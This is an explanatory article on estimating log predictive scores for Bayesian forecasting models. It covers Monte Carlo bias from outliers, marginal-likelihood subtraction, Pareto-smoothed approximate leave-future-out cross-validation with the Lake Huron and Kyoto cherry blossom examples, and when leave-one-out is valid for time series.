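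A normal approximation has the wrong tails whenever the predictive distribution is not normal. If the predictive distribution is a Student's t with 14 degrees of freedom, a normal curve with the same mean and variance scores only 0.004 nats lower per forecast on average, but 4.1 nats lower for an outcome five standard deviations from the centre. Krüger and colleagues show that the approximation ranks models only by their predictive means and variances, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. Their survey of published forecasts finds that most studies using the log score average over parameter draws. Clark's work on changing volatility in US data is among the studies that use the normal approximation.

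### Fifty draws against 20,000

Krüger and colleagues call a method consistent if its expected score approaches that of the exact predictive distribution as the number of draws grows. The normal approximation is inconsistent under both the log score and the CRPS unless the predictive distribution is normal. The parameter-draw average is consistent under the CRPS for every distribution with a finite mean.

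The log score requires stronger assumptions because it is very sensitive to the tails. For the parameter-draw average, Krüger and colleagues could prove consistency only when outcomes lie in a bounded interval and the density is continuous and positive throughout it. They believe weaker conditions would be enough. Kernel estimates need further conditions on h and on the dependence between draws, and these conditions are hard to check in practice.

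They then simulated the case of 14 degrees of freedom 1,000 times, using correlated draws like those that real samplers produce. Under the log score, averaging over 50 parameter draws gave a smaller median error than a kernel estimate from 20,000 simulated outcomes. Under the CRPS, this took 150 parameter draws. The kernel estimate's log score also varied widely between repetitions, even with large samples.

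A test on real data gave a similar result. Krüger and colleagues forecast US GDP growth for 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014, using a model that switches between two levels of volatility. They ran the sampler 16 times with different random seeds, keeping up to 40,000 draws per forecast. The parameter-draw average varied least between runs at every sample size and tended to have the best scores.

They also tested thinning, which means keeping only some of the draws, such as every tenth, to reduce the correlation between them. Keeping 4,000 of 40,000 draws was better than running the sampler for only 4,000, but using all 40,000 was better still. For the parameter-draw average, the loss from thinning was modest, so it makes sense when storage or later calculations require a small sample.

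Krüger and colleagues recommend averaging the predictive density over parameter draws wherever the model allows it. If only simulated outcomes are available, they suggest the CRPS, which software can compute from the simulations without estimating a density.

The figure of 50 draws applies to the average error over outcomes drawn from the predictive distribution. Few of those outcomes are extreme, and scoring an outlier accurately can take far more draws.

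### Why the score is too low on average

Gelman and colleagues assume there are enough draws to treat the computed score as exact. With a finite number of draws, the estimated density is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. Suppose the estimated density is equally likely to be 50% too high or 50% too low. The errors in the log score are then log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 0.5 = −0.69, which average −0.14. This bias is another case of Jensen's inequality, and it occurs even when the software correctly averages the densities before taking the logarithm.

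To find the size of the bias, let p be the exact density and write its estimate as p(1 + ε). The error ε averages zero, and its standard deviation r is the relative Monte Carlo error. Expanding the logarithm gives

log[p(1 + ε)] = log p + ε − ε²/2 + ε³/3 − …

On average the ε term vanishes and ε² equals r². If the later terms are small,

bias ≈ −r²/2

A relative error of 10% therefore lowers the expected score by 0.005 nats, and one of 50% lowers it by 0.125 nats. The score also varies between runs, with a standard deviation about equal to the relative error, so at 10% the random error of a single score is about 20 times the bias. The bias matters more when many scores are added, because it always has the same sign.

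With independent draws, r² is inversely proportional to their number, so ten times as many draws reduce the bias to a tenth. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (Domke and Sheldon, 2018) proves that, as the number of draws grows, the bias multiplied by that number approaches half the squared relative standard deviation of a single draw's density. Correlated draws give a less accurate estimate, so the calculation should use the effective number of draws, which is the number of independent draws that would be equally accurate.

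Large errors in the estimated score are more likely to be downward than upward. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) shows that the chance of the estimate being more than b nats too high is at most e⁻ᵇ, or about 5% for 3 nats. This limit holds because the density estimate is positive and correct on average. No similar limit applies to scores that are too low.

The approximation −r²/2 can fail badly when the densities have a heavy tail across the draws, with a few rare draws giving the outcome a far higher density than the rest. The series for log(1 + ε) converges only if the estimate is less than twice the exact density, and one such draw can push it well above that. *SUMO* (2020), a paper on removing this bias, notes that an earlier analysis had assumed convergence without stating it. Domke and Sheldon's proof requires the densities to have a finite variance and slightly more. If the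 variance is infinite, r²/2 is also infinite and can't be used to estimate the actual bias. Even with a finite variance, the approximation may become accurate only with far more draws than anyone would take.

### How an outlier leaves the average to a few draws

Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, showed that this error can affect which model a researcher chooses. They start with a normal model whose variance is known, so the exact score has a formula.

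Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1, and the posterior for their mean is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An outcome of 10 has a higher density under draws of the mean that are closer to 10, but such draws are rare. Weighting each draw by the density it gives the outcome produces the posterior we would get by adding the outcome to the data. That posterior is centred on 2, so half of the average density should come from draws above 2, which are more than four standard deviations from the centre of the original posterior. The table shows the results of applying Gustafsson and Villani's formula for r to 5,000 independent draws.

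| Outcome | Draws that supply half the average | Share of all draws | Relative error | Bias from −r²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.2% | Under 0.00001 nats |
| 5 | Above 1 | 1 in 44 | 7% | −0.003 nats |
| 10 | Above 2 | 1 in 31,600 | 1,120% | −63 nats |

For an outcome of 10, about 85% of runs with 5,000 draws contain no draw above 2, so they miss the part of the posterior that should supply half the average. The draws in those runs also vary less than they should, so a standard error calculated from them understates the error in the score. The bias of −63 nats is far too large, because the score would be only 9.9 nats too low even if all 5,000 draws were exactly zero.

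In simulations with 50 draws, Gustafsson and Villani found that the approximation closely matched the actual bias up to about three standard deviations, then departed from it. Within that range, the approximate bias grows exponentially with the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast. The bias shrinks with more training data, which narrows the posterior, and grows with the number of variables. In the same setting, with 50 draws and a squared distance equal to the number of variables, the approximation gives a bias of 0.002 nats for one variable and 0.21 nats for twenty.

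The problem is worse when the variance is also unknown. The exact predictive distribution is then a Student's t, but the estimate from a finite number of draws is a mixture of normal densities, whose tails fall much faster. Gustafsson and Villani fitted such a model to five observations and plotted 50 estimates of its predictive density, each from 100 draws. The estimates looked accurate on an ordinary scale, but on a log scale they were visibly far below the exact density in the tails.

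Agrawal and Domke (2025), in *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation*, report more extreme cases, in which estimates from a million draws are sometimes wrong by hundreds of nats. They identify three causes that apply even when the draws come from the exact posterior: test data that differ from the training data, many unknown quantities, and a test set that is large relative to the training set. They try importance sampling as a possible remedy, using a distribution trained to produce more of the draws that contribute most to the estimate.

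### Subtracting two marginal likelihoods

As a remedy, Gustafsson and Villani estimate the log marginal likelihoods of the full data and the training data, then subtract the second from the first to get the total one-step score. The treatment of vague priors in the stock-return models relies on the same identity. Statisticians in the 1990s studied this quantity as the partial marginal likelihood, mainly to compare models with very vague priors, but few have used it to compute predictive scores.

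The method is useful only if the marginal likelihoods are accurate. One way to estimate them, which Siddhartha Chib proposed in 1995, rearranges Bayes' rule:

p(y) = p(y | θ*) p(θ*) / p(θ* | y)

The equation holds for any parameter value θ*, so the modeller can choose one near the peak of the posterior. An outlier enters the equation through p(y | θ*), which software computes exactly. Simulation is needed only to estimate p(θ* | y), the posterior density at θ*, and many draws fall near the peak.

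The outcome of 10 in the earlier example can serve as a check, with the current posterior as the prior. The new posterior is centred on 2, so θ* = 2 is a good choice. At that value, the log density of the outcome is −32.919, the log prior density is −8.226, and the log posterior density is −0.114. The score is therefore −32.919 − 8.226 + 0.114 = −41.031, which matches the exact answer and requires no draws in the far tail.

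Chib's method works best with Gibbs sampling, which draws each group of parameters from a known distribution given the others. Bridge sampling is more general and estimates the marginal likelihood by comparing the posterior with a simpler distribution fitted to the same draws. In the example with unknown variance, both methods had virtually no bias even for the most extreme outliers, and their standard errors did not grow as the outcome became more extreme.

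### One quarter in 1980

Gustafsson and Villani then applied both approaches to a vector autoregression for US GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. They trained it on 43 quarters from 1959 to 1969 and scored it on the next 200, up to the end of 2019. They used the scores to choose the setting that controls how strongly the Minnesota prior pulls the coefficients towards its own values. They repeated the search five times with different random seeds and 5,000 draws per fit. With the usual average, the search picked a different setting every time, ranging from 0.30 to 0.80, whereas with subtraction it picked 0.55 four times and 0.50 once.

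Much of the instability came from the third quarter of 1980, during the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation under Paul Volcker, when the federal funds rate was unexpectedly low under the model. Across 200 runs at a single setting, the usual score for that quarter varied widely, and in most runs it was clearly below the estimate from subtraction. Even with 20,000 draws, the score for that quarter could differ by 4 to 5 nats between runs. A researcher needs an accurate score for that quarter to decide whether it should count for so much.

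Replacing the normal errors with Student's t errors with five degrees of freedom made the quarter much less surprising and stabilised the usual average. For single quarters without outliers, the usual average was in fact the less noisy method, because subtraction combines the errors of two estimates. Over all 200 quarters, subtraction was still more precise. Gustafsson and Villani ran each method 50 times on the Student's t model, with 2,000 draws per fit:

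| Method | Mean total score | Standard deviation between runs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual average | −921.34 | 0.54 | 27.0 |
| Subtraction, Chib's method | −921.22 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| Subtraction, bridge sampling | −921.20 | 0.09 | 470.5 |

These figures also agree with the bias formula. If the errors in different quarters are independent, the total bias should be about half the variance between runs, or ½ × 0.54² = 0.15 nats, and the usual average is 0.12 to 0.14 nats below the other two. Chib's method is fast because it needs two fits instead of 200. Bridge sampling took longer because it used a slower sampler.

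### Whether the rankings changed

The five searches show that the preferred prior can depend on the random seed. A second experiment compares two models whose exact scores are known. Both are regressions that predict winning times in 35 Scottish hill races from distance and height climbed. They differ only in their priors. One prior shrinks the coefficients mildly towards zero, and the other hardly shrinks them.

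Gustafsson and Villani scored both models by leave-one-out cross-validation, using importance sampling to avoid refitting. The Pareto k-hat diagnostic flagged about 2.4 of the 35 races per run as unreliable. The standard advice is to refit the model without each flagged race and average the density over the new draws. But the flagged races are often outliers, and one of them, Knock Hill, is extreme. With this method, the two models' total scores overlapped over 400 runs of 1,000 draws each, so which model appeared better could depend on the random seed. When they scored the flagged races by subtraction instead, the totals were clearly separated.

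The usual average therefore made rankings unreliable in both experiments, but the paper does not report how often the hill-race ranking reversed. Both experiments compare versions of one model with different priors, so their scores are likely to be close. A Monte Carlo error of a few nats would not have changed the order of t-GARCH and GARCH, which were 257 nats apart.

Subtraction relies on marginal likelihoods, which are harder to estimate in models with many parameters or irregular posteriors, though the usual average also performs worse in such models. With a rolling window, every forecast needs its own pair of marginal likelihoods. Subtraction can leave out a period such as the COVID-19 pandemic, but this requires marginal likelihoods at the period's start and end.

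The Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution around its peak, needed less computation for the hill races. It required only two optimisations and came very close to the exact score.

### Integrating out latent states

Sometimes part of the average can be computed exactly. In the normal model with unknown variance, the modeller can integrate out the variance for each draw of the mean, which gives a mixture of Student's t curves. This mixture fits the tails much better than a mixture of normal curves. Gustafsson and Villani found that using it substantially reduced both bias and noise for severe outliers, though subtraction was still more accurate.

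Many time-series models contain latent states, unobserved quantities that change over time, such as a slowly drifting trend. *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* (2016) compares ways to score models whose regression coefficients drift. The simplest is to simulate the next state for each posterior draw and compute the density of the outcome given that state. This can be very imprecise when the observation noise is much smaller than the uncertainty about the state, because only the few simulated states close to the outcome contribute to the estimate.

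Suppose the forecast for the next state has a standard deviation of 1 and the observation noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 simulated states, the relative error is about 8% for an outcome at the centre of the forecast and 77% for an outcome 3 units from it. The Kalman filter, a set of updating equations for models with normal errors, removes this source of error. For each draw of the fixed parameters, it gives the exact mean and variance of the next observation, including the uncertainty about the state, so the score needs an average over the fixed parameters only. The 2016 paper reports that this method outperformed both the simpler average and kernel smoothing. The R package shrinkTVP uses it to compute log scores, as *Shrinkage in the Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework Using the R Package shrinkTVP* (2019) explains.

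### A check on the largest draw

The log-sum-exp calculation keeps tiny densities from being rounded to zero, but it does nothing about important draws that are missing from the sample.

Log-sum-exp can also show whether one draw dominates the average. It gives the logarithm of the summed densities, so subtracting it from the largest log density gives the logarithm of the largest draw's share of the average. If the log densities of three draws are −40, −45 and −46, the first draw supplies 99% of the average. With thousands of draws, a share of even 10% for one draw means that another run could give a noticeably different score. A small share does not guarantee accuracy, since the draws that matter most may be absent. Repeating the calculation with new seeds helps reveal this, but if those draws are rare enough, every run may miss them and give a similar score that is too low.

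## Lake Huron and Kyoto cherry blossoms: scoring forecasts without constant refitting

Leave-future-out cross-validation (LFO) is slow because each forecast needs its own posterior. For a series of N observations with a minimum history of L, forecasting one step ahead requires N − L fits. If one fit takes five minutes, 727 forecasts take about 60 hours, and comparing four models takes about ten days. Almost all of that time is spent on fitting, since computing a score from posterior draws is quick.

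Bürkner and colleagues avoid most refitting by reusing the draws from an earlier fit. They weight the draws to account for newer observations, and refit only when a diagnostic shows that the weights have become unreliable. They tested the method on simulated series, water levels in Lake Huron, and cherry blossom dates in Kyoto.

### Weighting draws by the new data

Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution, the target, using draws from another, the proposal. Each draw gets a weight r, the target density divided by the proposal density at that draw, so values that are too rare in the proposal count for more. The average of any quantity h(θ) under the target is then approximately

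Σₛ rₛ h(θₛ) / Σₛ rₛ

The formula divides by the sum of the weights, so multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the result. Modellers can therefore use it with posterior densities, which they can usually compute only up to a constant factor.

Suppose the last fit used the first i* observations, and the forecaster now needs the posterior given the first i. By Bayes' rule, each posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of its data. The prior and the likelihood of the first i* observations cancel in the ratio, which leaves

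r(θ) = Πⱼ p(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, θ), with j running from i* + 1 to i.

A draw's weight is therefore the density it gives to the observations that have arrived since the last fit, so draws that predicted those observations well count for more.

Take a model fitted to 20 observations, with only three posterior draws.

| | Draw A | Draw B | Draw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of observation 21 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
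| Weight after observation 21 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Density of observation 22 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Weight after observation 22 | 0.545 | 0.409 | 0.045 |

We forecast observation 21 without weights because the draws come from the right posterior. Its density is the plain average, 0.167, and its log score is −1.79. The forecast of observation 22 should also reflect observation 21, so we weight each draw by its share of the total density, 0.50. The weighted average is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.22, which gives a log score of −1.51. Without the weights, the density would be 0.20 and the score −1.61. For observation 23, we multiply each weight by the density in the third row and rescale the products to add up to 1.

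### Pareto smoothing and k-hat

As observations accumulate, the weights become very uneven. If one draw gives each of 30 new observations 20% more density than another draw, its weight becomes 237 times as large. A few draws can then dominate the average, even in a sample of thousands.

Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) steadies the largest weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the software takes the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2 × S and 3√S for S draws. With 4,000 draws, M is 189. The software fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution, to these weights and replaces them with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve. The largest weight therefore becomes roughly the largest value expected in a sample of 189 from the fitted distribution.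 No smoothed weight may exceed the largest raw weight.

The fitted curve's shape parameter, k, is estimated by k-hat and measures how heavy the tail is. When k is positive, the weights have finite moments only up to order 1/k. If k is below 0.5, their variance is finite, and halving the error of the weighted estimate takes four times as many draws. If k is between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite, and the error shrinks in proportion to S^(k−1), where S is the number of draws. Halving the error takes about 10 times as many draws when k is 0.7, and about 1,000 times as many when k is 0.9. Software therefore warns when k-hat is above 0.7. For small samples the limit is stricter, at 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), which is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000.

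Vehtari and colleagues illustrate the method with an exponential target that has a mean of 1 and exponential proposals with smaller means. Here k equals 1 minus the proposal's mean, so a proposal with a mean of 0.5 gives k = 0.5, and one with a mean of 0.1 gives k = 0.9. A proposal that is too narrow rarely produces large values, so the few it does produce get very large weights. A proposal that is too wide is much less harmful here. If its mean is 2, for example, no weight can exceed 2.

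However, a wide proposal can be unsafe in models with many parameters, because the upper limit on the weights can be so high that the estimate behaves as if there were no limit. Vehtari and colleagues recommend k-hat partly because it also detects this problem.

### The forward algorithm

Bürkner and colleagues combine these pieces as follows:

1. Fit the model to the first L observations and score the forecast of the next one with equal weights.
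2. Once that observation is available, multiply each draw's raw weight by the density the draw gave it. Smooth the weights and calculate k-hat.
3. If k-hat is 0.7 or lower, score the next forecast with the weighted average of the draws' densities.
4. If k-hat is above 0.7, refit the model to all the observations so far, make the weights equal again, and score the next forecast from the new draws.
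5. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the series.

Forecasts made just after a refit need no approximation. With several independent series, a modeller can run the algorithm on each and add the scores. If the series depend on one another, the modeller has to compute the weights from the joint density of all the series at each date.

For a model with a fixed set of parameters, refits should become rarer as a series grows. One more observation adds 5% to a series of 20 and can shift the posterior noticeably, but it adds only 0.2% to a series of 500. The method should therefore save proportionally more work on longer series.

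### Weights for leaving one observation out

Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) uses importance sampling in the opposite direction. The software fits the model to all the data and then removes the influence of a single observation. Since that observation multiplied the posterior by p(yᵢ | θ), removing it means dividing by the same amount. Vehtari and colleagues therefore weight each draw by 1/p(yᵢ | θ). Before any smoothing, the estimated density simplifies to the harmonic mean of the draws' densities:

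p(yᵢ | all other data) ≈ 1 / [ (1/S) Σₛ 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ) ]

If the three draws above came from a fit to the whole series, their densities for observation 21 would give raw weights of 3.3, 6.7 and 20. Draw C, which predicted the observation worst, would get two-thirds of the total weight. The LOO density would be 0.10 and the log score −2.30. The plain average would give a log score of −1.79, but that would be an in-sample score.

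These weights are harder to control than the forward ones because the proposal, the posterior given all the data, is usually narrower than the target, the posterior without the observation, as in the exponential example. An outlier makes this worse because some draws give it almost no density and get huge weights. But LOO removes only one observation at a time, so a single fit is often enough for the whole data set.

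### Six simulated models

Bürkner and colleagues first checked the forward algorithm on series of 200 observations, with a minimum history of 25. They used six models, which combined a constant mean, a linear trend or a quadratic trend with errors that were either independent or followed a second-order autoregression, AR(2), in which each error depends on the previous two. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, horizon (one or four steps) and k-hat threshold (0.5, 0.6 or 0.7), and compared the results with exact LFO.

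The approximate scores were unbiased and stayed close to the exact ones for all six models. The average share of observations that required a refit never exceeded 3%, or about five refits in 175 one-step forecasts. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 added a few refits but did not make the scores noticeably more accurate. Across the experiments, the method cut computing time by a factor of roughly 25 to 100. LOO, in contrast, overestimated one-step performance for every model except the constant one, most of all for models with a trend.

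The simulations are limited because the fitted model always had the same form as the process that generated the data. Bürkner and colleagues chose this for convenience and point out that LFO does not require it. A model with the wrong form may assign low probability to more observations, which make the weights uneven, so it could need more refits.

They also ran the algorithm backwards, starting with a fit to the whole series and removing the latest observations one at a time by dividing by their densities. The table shows the average share of observations that required a refit for one-step forecasts.

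| Model | Forward, threshold 0.7 | Backward, threshold 0.7 | Backward, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Linear | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Quadratic | 2% | 9% | 12% |
| AR(2) only | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| AR(2) and linear | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| AR(2) and quadratic | 2% | 8% | 12% |

In backward LFO, the proposal is fitted to more data than the target and is therefore too narrow, whereas in forward LFO it is fitted to less data and is usually too wide, which is less of a problem for importance sampling. Backward LFO also needed the stricter threshold of 0.6, because its scores could be slightly too high at 0.7. An error from removing one influential observation carries over to every earlier date until the next refit. For quadratic trends, backward LFO with the 0.6 threshold therefore needed about six times as many refits as forward LFO.

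Backward LFO can start from the fit to all the data, which most analysts already have. The simulations suggest that working backward saves this one fit but requires many additional ones.

### Results for Lake Huron and Kyoto

The Lake Huron data are 98 annual water levels in feet, from 1875 to 1972. Successive levels are strongly correlated, and the levels drift downwards over time. Bürkner and colleagues fitted an AR(4) model, which uses the previous four years to predict the next, and started scoring its forecasts after the first 20 years of data.

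The cherry blossom record is much longer. It has one date per year, with gaps, for a total of 827 dates between 812 and 2015. The model is a smooth curve through time with random scatter around it. The curve has to follow a long stable stretch and then a clear recent shift towards earlier blossoms. Scoring started after the first 100 dates.

| | Lake Huron | Cherry blossoms |
|---|---|---|
| One-step forecasts | 78 | 727 |
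| Refits | 3 | 6 |
| Exact LFO | −93.48 | −2345.7 |
| Approximate LFO | −93.62 | −2344.9 |
| LOO | −88.9 | −2340.3 |
| LOO minus exact LFO, per forecast | 0.059 | 0.007 |

The approximation is off by 0.14 nats for the lake and 0.8 nats for the blossoms, or about 0.002 and 0.001 nats per forecast. Individual forecasts also scored nearly the same under both methods, so the totals don't agree just because large errors cancel. The lake model needed one refit for every 26 forecasts and the blossom model one for every 121, consistent with the expectation that the approximation saves more work on longer series.

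The average scores are easier to interpret as standard deviations. For Lake Huron, the exact score of −93.48 over 78 forecasts is −1.20 per year, which is the average score of a well-calibrated normal forecast with a standard deviation of 0.8 feet. For the blossoms, the equivalent standard deviation is about six days.

Stan's current guide to the method repeats the lake analysis with newer software. The exact score is −92.31, the approximate one −92.44, and LOO gives −88.7. The largest error in any single forecast is 0.08 nats. This time the algorithm refitted the model only once after the initial fit, after observation 54. The exact scores from the two analyses differ by 1.2 nats, perhaps because the prior or the software changed. This difference is about nine times the importance-sampling error in either analysis.

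Neither error is large compared with the uncertainty from having only 78 years to score. The guide reports a standard error of 6.4 nats for the LOO total, and the exact LFO total should have a similar one.

### Why −411 is not worse than −93

Bürkner and colleagues also scored forecasts four years ahead. For Lake Huron, the exact total is −411.41 and the approximate one is −412.78. These totals can't be compared directly with the one-step total of −93.48 because they include more yearly contributions. Each four-step score covers a block of four years, and a new block starts every year, so the 75 overlapping blocks contain 300 yearly contributions. The one-step total contains 78. The average per yearly contribution is −1.37 for the exact four-step scores and −1.20 for the one-step scores.

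Even the scores per year need care because, as with the stock-return models, a block's exact joint score is the sum of its one-step scores. In the example with three draws, the joint density of observations 21 and 22 is 0.037, the average of 0.060, 0.045 and 0.005. Multiplying the two one-step densities, 0.167 and 0.22, gives the same result.

The cherry blossom results agree with this rule. The 724 blocks contain 2,896 contributions, which at the one-step average of −3.23 come to about −9,344, close to the reported four-step total of −9,348.3. For Lake Huron, the same calculation gives about −360, but the reported total is about 50 nats lower. The likely reason is that the software predicts the later years in each block from simulated values of the earlier years instead of their actual values. According to Stan's guide, this dependence on other predicted values makes approximate four-step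 scores more variable for autoregressions. In the guide's own analysis, the approximate four-step total is 3.6 nats below the exact one, compared with 0.1 nats for one step.

The four-step total for the lake therefore reflects the difficulty of forecasting further ahead, while the total for the blossoms is close to four times the one-step total. Two models' four-step totals are comparable if both models forecast the same blocks and the software treats them the same way. Because the blocks overlap, Bürkner and colleagues suggest using only every fourth block to calculate a standard error.

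### Is leave-one-out wrong for time series?

LOO overestimated forecasting performance in both case studies. LFO is the appropriate method for estimating how well a model will forecast. But each case study has only one model, so neither shows that LOO would choose the wrong model from several.

The size of the overestimate depends on what the analyst leaves out. Suppose a series is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we delete a value and predict it from the values on both sides, the variance of the prediction is half that of a one-step forecast. This raises the expected score by 0.35 nats per observation, or 27 nats over 78 observations. The LOO score for Lake Huron was only 4.6 nats higher, because the published code still predicts each level from preceding levels alone. It puts each year's level in a table row with the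 levels of the preceding years, then leaves out one row. Later years can therefore affect the prediction only through the estimated parameters.

In August 2018, Vehtari answered a colleague's claim that LOO can "fail catastrophically and silently" for data such as time series. His reply, *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid*, starts from the purpose of the analysis. A researcher might want to know whether more or fewer babies were born on certain special days during a past period. This isn't forecasting, so it is sensible to use births on later days to estimate the general level.

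Vehtari draws a related distinction between two parts of a single model in the Stan forum thread *Leave-future-out cross-validation for time-series models*. Many models have one part for how a latent state changes over time and another for how observations scatter around it. In a model of hospital admissions, for example, the first might be a drifting infection rate and the second a distribution for each week's count. He thinks LOO is probably enough for choosing the count distribution, since that part does not depend on time. For choosing how the infection rate drifts, LOO might be enough, but LFO would be better. He guesses, without giving an experiment to support it, that the two methods usually rank models in the same order, with LOO showing smaller differences when the models differ in the part that changes over time.

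Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) go further in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, defending ordinary K-fold cross-validation for pure autoregressions, which predict a series only from its own past. They require the model's errors to be uncorrelated. If the rows contain enough past values, the error in one row doesn't help predict the error in another, so training on later rows does little harm. K-fold cross-validation also uses the data more fully than a single test period at the end of the series. In their experiments, it compared favourably with such a test period and with methods designed for time series.

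The condition excludes models with too few past values, whose errors remain correlated. Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, which documents an R function based on this work, recommends a Ljung–Box test, a standard check for correlation between residuals. If the test finds correlation, the model is probably underfitting and its cross-validated errors may be too low, so the analyst should not use them. As a remedy for correlated errors, *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes dropping a few observations on each side of the test point so that the training data are less closely related to it.

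In December 2025, Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, showed that uncorrelated errors are not enough to remove the bias. The argument concerns squared error. Let μ be the true mean of an observation given its past, ε the random shock added to it, and m the prediction from a model fitted to the other rows. The squared error is

(μ + ε − m)² = ε² + (μ − m)² + 2με − 2mε

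ε² is the same for every model, and (μ − m)² is the error that should decide the ranking. 2με averages zero, so cross-validation ranks models correctly on average if 2mε does too, as it does when observations are independent. In an autoregression, however, this year's value includes the shock ε and is a predictor in next year's row. Training on that row makes m depend on ε, so the average of 2mε is generally not zero. This bias can differ between models and so change their ranking.

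This result corrects the theory, but its practical importance is unclear. Lusompa shows that the bias normally disappears as the series grows, but does not estimate its size or cover the log score. The proof also does not show that LFO would choose better, because LFO avoids the bias but trains on less data.

### Which method picks the better autoregression

Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) measured that disadvantage with log scores in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*. They simulated series in which each value depended on the previous two values and on two outside predictors. Both candidate models were wrong because they used only one previous value. The better model included one of the predictors, and the other included neither. They varied how strongly each value depended on the past and counted how often each method chose the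 worse model.

In series of 100 observations, LFO chose the worse model substantially more often than methods that also trained on later data. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to LFO's smaller training sets and conclude that the best design is unlikely to discard all later observations.

The choice between pointwise and joint scoring of the held-out data mattered even more. When dependence on the past was weak, the two did about equally well. As it became stronger, pointwise methods selected the worse model more often, and almost every time in the most extreme case, while the performance of joint scores changed little.

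A pointwise score over a held-out block cannot detect forecast errors that appear only in how successive values move together. Suppose two successive values each have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a pointwise score of −2.84. Their joint scores are −1.53 and −11.01, respectively, because a jump from 1 to −1 is very unlikely when successive values are so strongly correlated.

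These results support Vehtari's preference for K-fold cross-validation with a joint score when the task is to choose a model, but they come from a narrow setting. Cooper and colleagues tested only the choice of outside predictors and left the choice of autoregressive terms to future work. They centred the priors for the predictors' effects on the true values, and for their most detailed results they treated the noise variance and the autoregressive terms as fixed. When the omitted predictor had a stronger effect, most methods led to the correct choice unless dependence on the past was very strong.

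Cooper and colleagues advise checking each model's residuals first and improving the model if they are correlated. If dependence is fairly weak, an analyst can try LOO with PSIS and accept a clear result. Otherwise, they recommend a joint score on held-out blocks, even if the task is to forecast one step ahead. This requires refitting the model, because removing a whole block usually makes the importance weights too uneven for PSIS. The blocks must be long enough to capture the dependence between successive values, but very long blocks or gaps leave too little training data.

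"Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models" does not claim that methods using later data accurately estimate forecasting performance. A researcher who needs to choose a model and accurately estimate its forecasting performance can select it by K-fold cross-validation and then run leave-future-out cross-validation (LFO) on it.

### Software for approximate LFO

The R package loo, ArviZ for Python and Julia, and the Python package Pyro all implement PSIS. Approximate LFO takes more work because loo provides the smoothing and k-hat but no single function for the whole procedure. Stan's guide gives a loop of about 40 lines that users can adapt, with a separate version for forecasts several steps ahead.

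The R package mvgam, which fits forecasting models with smooth curves and autoregressive terms, has a function called lfo_cv. In version 1.1.2, it refits when k-hat exceeds 0.7 and forecasts one step ahead by default, though users can choose a longer horizon. The default minimum history is 30 time points, or fewer if the series is too short to leave ten for scoring. The package's documentation describes this figure as essentially arbitrary and advises users to set their own. For a model with yearly seasons, 30 months of data include each calendar month only two or three times, so the first few scores may reflect the prior more than the model's usual forecasts.

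Other researchers are extending both parts of the method. Naguib (2026), in *Leave-Future-Out Beyond Time Series*, applies LFO to survival models, which predict the time until an event, by splitting the data at calendar dates. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) studies the smoothing step in algorithms that move a set of weighted draws from one distribution to the next. Bürkner and colleagues note that such algorithms could produce LFO scores as a by-product of fitting the model, using their own rules to decide when to replace the draws.

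## Thirty-seven test cases: when a cross-validation score can be trusted

Bürkner and colleagues judged their approximation by how closely it matched refitting the model for every forecast. Like most studies of cross-validation, theirs treated refitting as exact. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (November 2026), Vehtari and Bockting showed that a refitted score can be wrong by tens of nats. They scored up to 37 combinations of a model and a data set 100 times each, changing only the random seed, so any differences between scores for the same combination were Monte Carlo error. Each run used 4,000 posterior draws.

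Nineteen of the test cases use leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO), and the other 18 leave out a whole group at a time, such as all the measurements of one person. The data left out at one time are called a fold. The datasets include cockroach catches in apartments, exam results and pupil sizes. Most are not time series, and no test case holds out later observations to be predicted from earlier ones. Vehtari and Bockting chose many of the cases because they were difficult, so the counts below do not measure how often each method fails in ordinary use.

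### How errors add up over folds

A cross-validation total is a sum, so its error is the sum of the errors in the folds. That error has a random part, which changes from run to run, and a bias, which is the average error over many runs. Vehtari and Bockting estimate both from a single run and combine them:

predicted error = √(random error² + bias²)

Cooper, Vehtari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov chain Monte Carlo* that when every fold has its own refit, the random errors are independent and their variances add. If each of 316 folds has a random error of 0.1 nats, the total has a random error of 0.1 × √316, or 1.8 nats. The Jensen bias of each fold is about half its squared random error, or −0.005 nats, which adds up to −1.6 nats. Together, the random error and bias give the total a predicted error of 2.4 nats. Four times as many draws would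 halve the random error and cut the bias to a quarter, bringing the predicted error just below 1 nat.

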